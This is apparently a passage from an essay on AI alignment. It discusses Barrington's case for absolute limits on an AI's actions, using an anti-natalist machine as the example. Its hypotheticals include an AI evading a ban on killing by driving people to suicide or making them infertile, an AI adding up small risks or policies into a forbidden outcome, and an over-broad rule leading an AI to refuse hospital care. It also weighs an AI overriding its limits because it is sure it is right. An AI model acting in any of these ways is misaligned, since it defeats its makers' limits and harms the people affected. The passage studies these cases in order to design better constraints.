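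Barrington also explains why limiting an AI's actions is safer than teaching it a comforting falsehood. Engineers could try to protect humanity by teaching an AI that people are more valuable than any other beings could be. If that is false, the AI might discover the error or draw strange conclusions from it. For instance, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and replace us with beings that have our DNA but no feelings. Similarly, engineers could teach Metzinger's machine that every life is worth starting, but it might then see no reason to prevent lives of constant agony. Under an absolute limit on its actions, the machine could believe that humanity should die out and still do nothing to bring that about.

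The wording of such a limit matters. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they killed themselves. An anti-natalist machine under the same rule could more easily make people infertile.

Absolute limits also need a way to handle small risks. If a duty not to kill outweighed every benefit, an AI could not drive to the supermarket, because it might hit someone. Barrington therefore proposes rounding a sufficiently small expected breach of duty down to zero, so that ordinary benefits can decide the matter. But an AI might then take many small risks that add up to a near-certain death, so Barrington suggests allowing it less risk once it has taken some.

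A limit on reducing births would need the same protection. A housing policy that lowers the birth rate by 0.1 per cent may be harmless, and a machine that could never recommend such a policy would be a poor adviser on housing. But a machine that recommended hundreds of them could gradually cause a large fall in births that it was forbidden to cause all at once.

### Blocking a correct discovery

One objection to a fixed limit is that it also stops a machine that is right. Barrington accepts that an AI attempting mass murder might have correctly concluded that the killing would produce the most value. A limit set by a slave owner in 1800, like a veto in advance, might have made a machine resist abolition.

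Anti-natalism differs from abolition because people convinced by it can stop having children without a machine's help, whereas slaves could not free themselves just by being convinced that slavery was wrong. A rule that lets the machine argue for its conclusion but not impose it therefore protects only those who remain unconvinced, and does not stop the people the machine persuades from acting on that conclusion.

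An anti-natalist will reply that it does so at their children's expense. Barrington's argument about who has the right to decide offers an answer. We do not let elected officials do whatever they think will produce the most value. A few engineers have even less right to build a machine that destroys people's lives and communities for the sake of a better world, whether or not the machine has calculated correctly.

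A limit can also forbid too much. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no more children and asked a machine to care for them in old age. If its makers had forbidden it to assist in human extinction by any means, it might refuse to run the hospitals, because the promise of good care would make childlessness easier to choose. A narrower ban on killing, coercion and deception would let it look after them.
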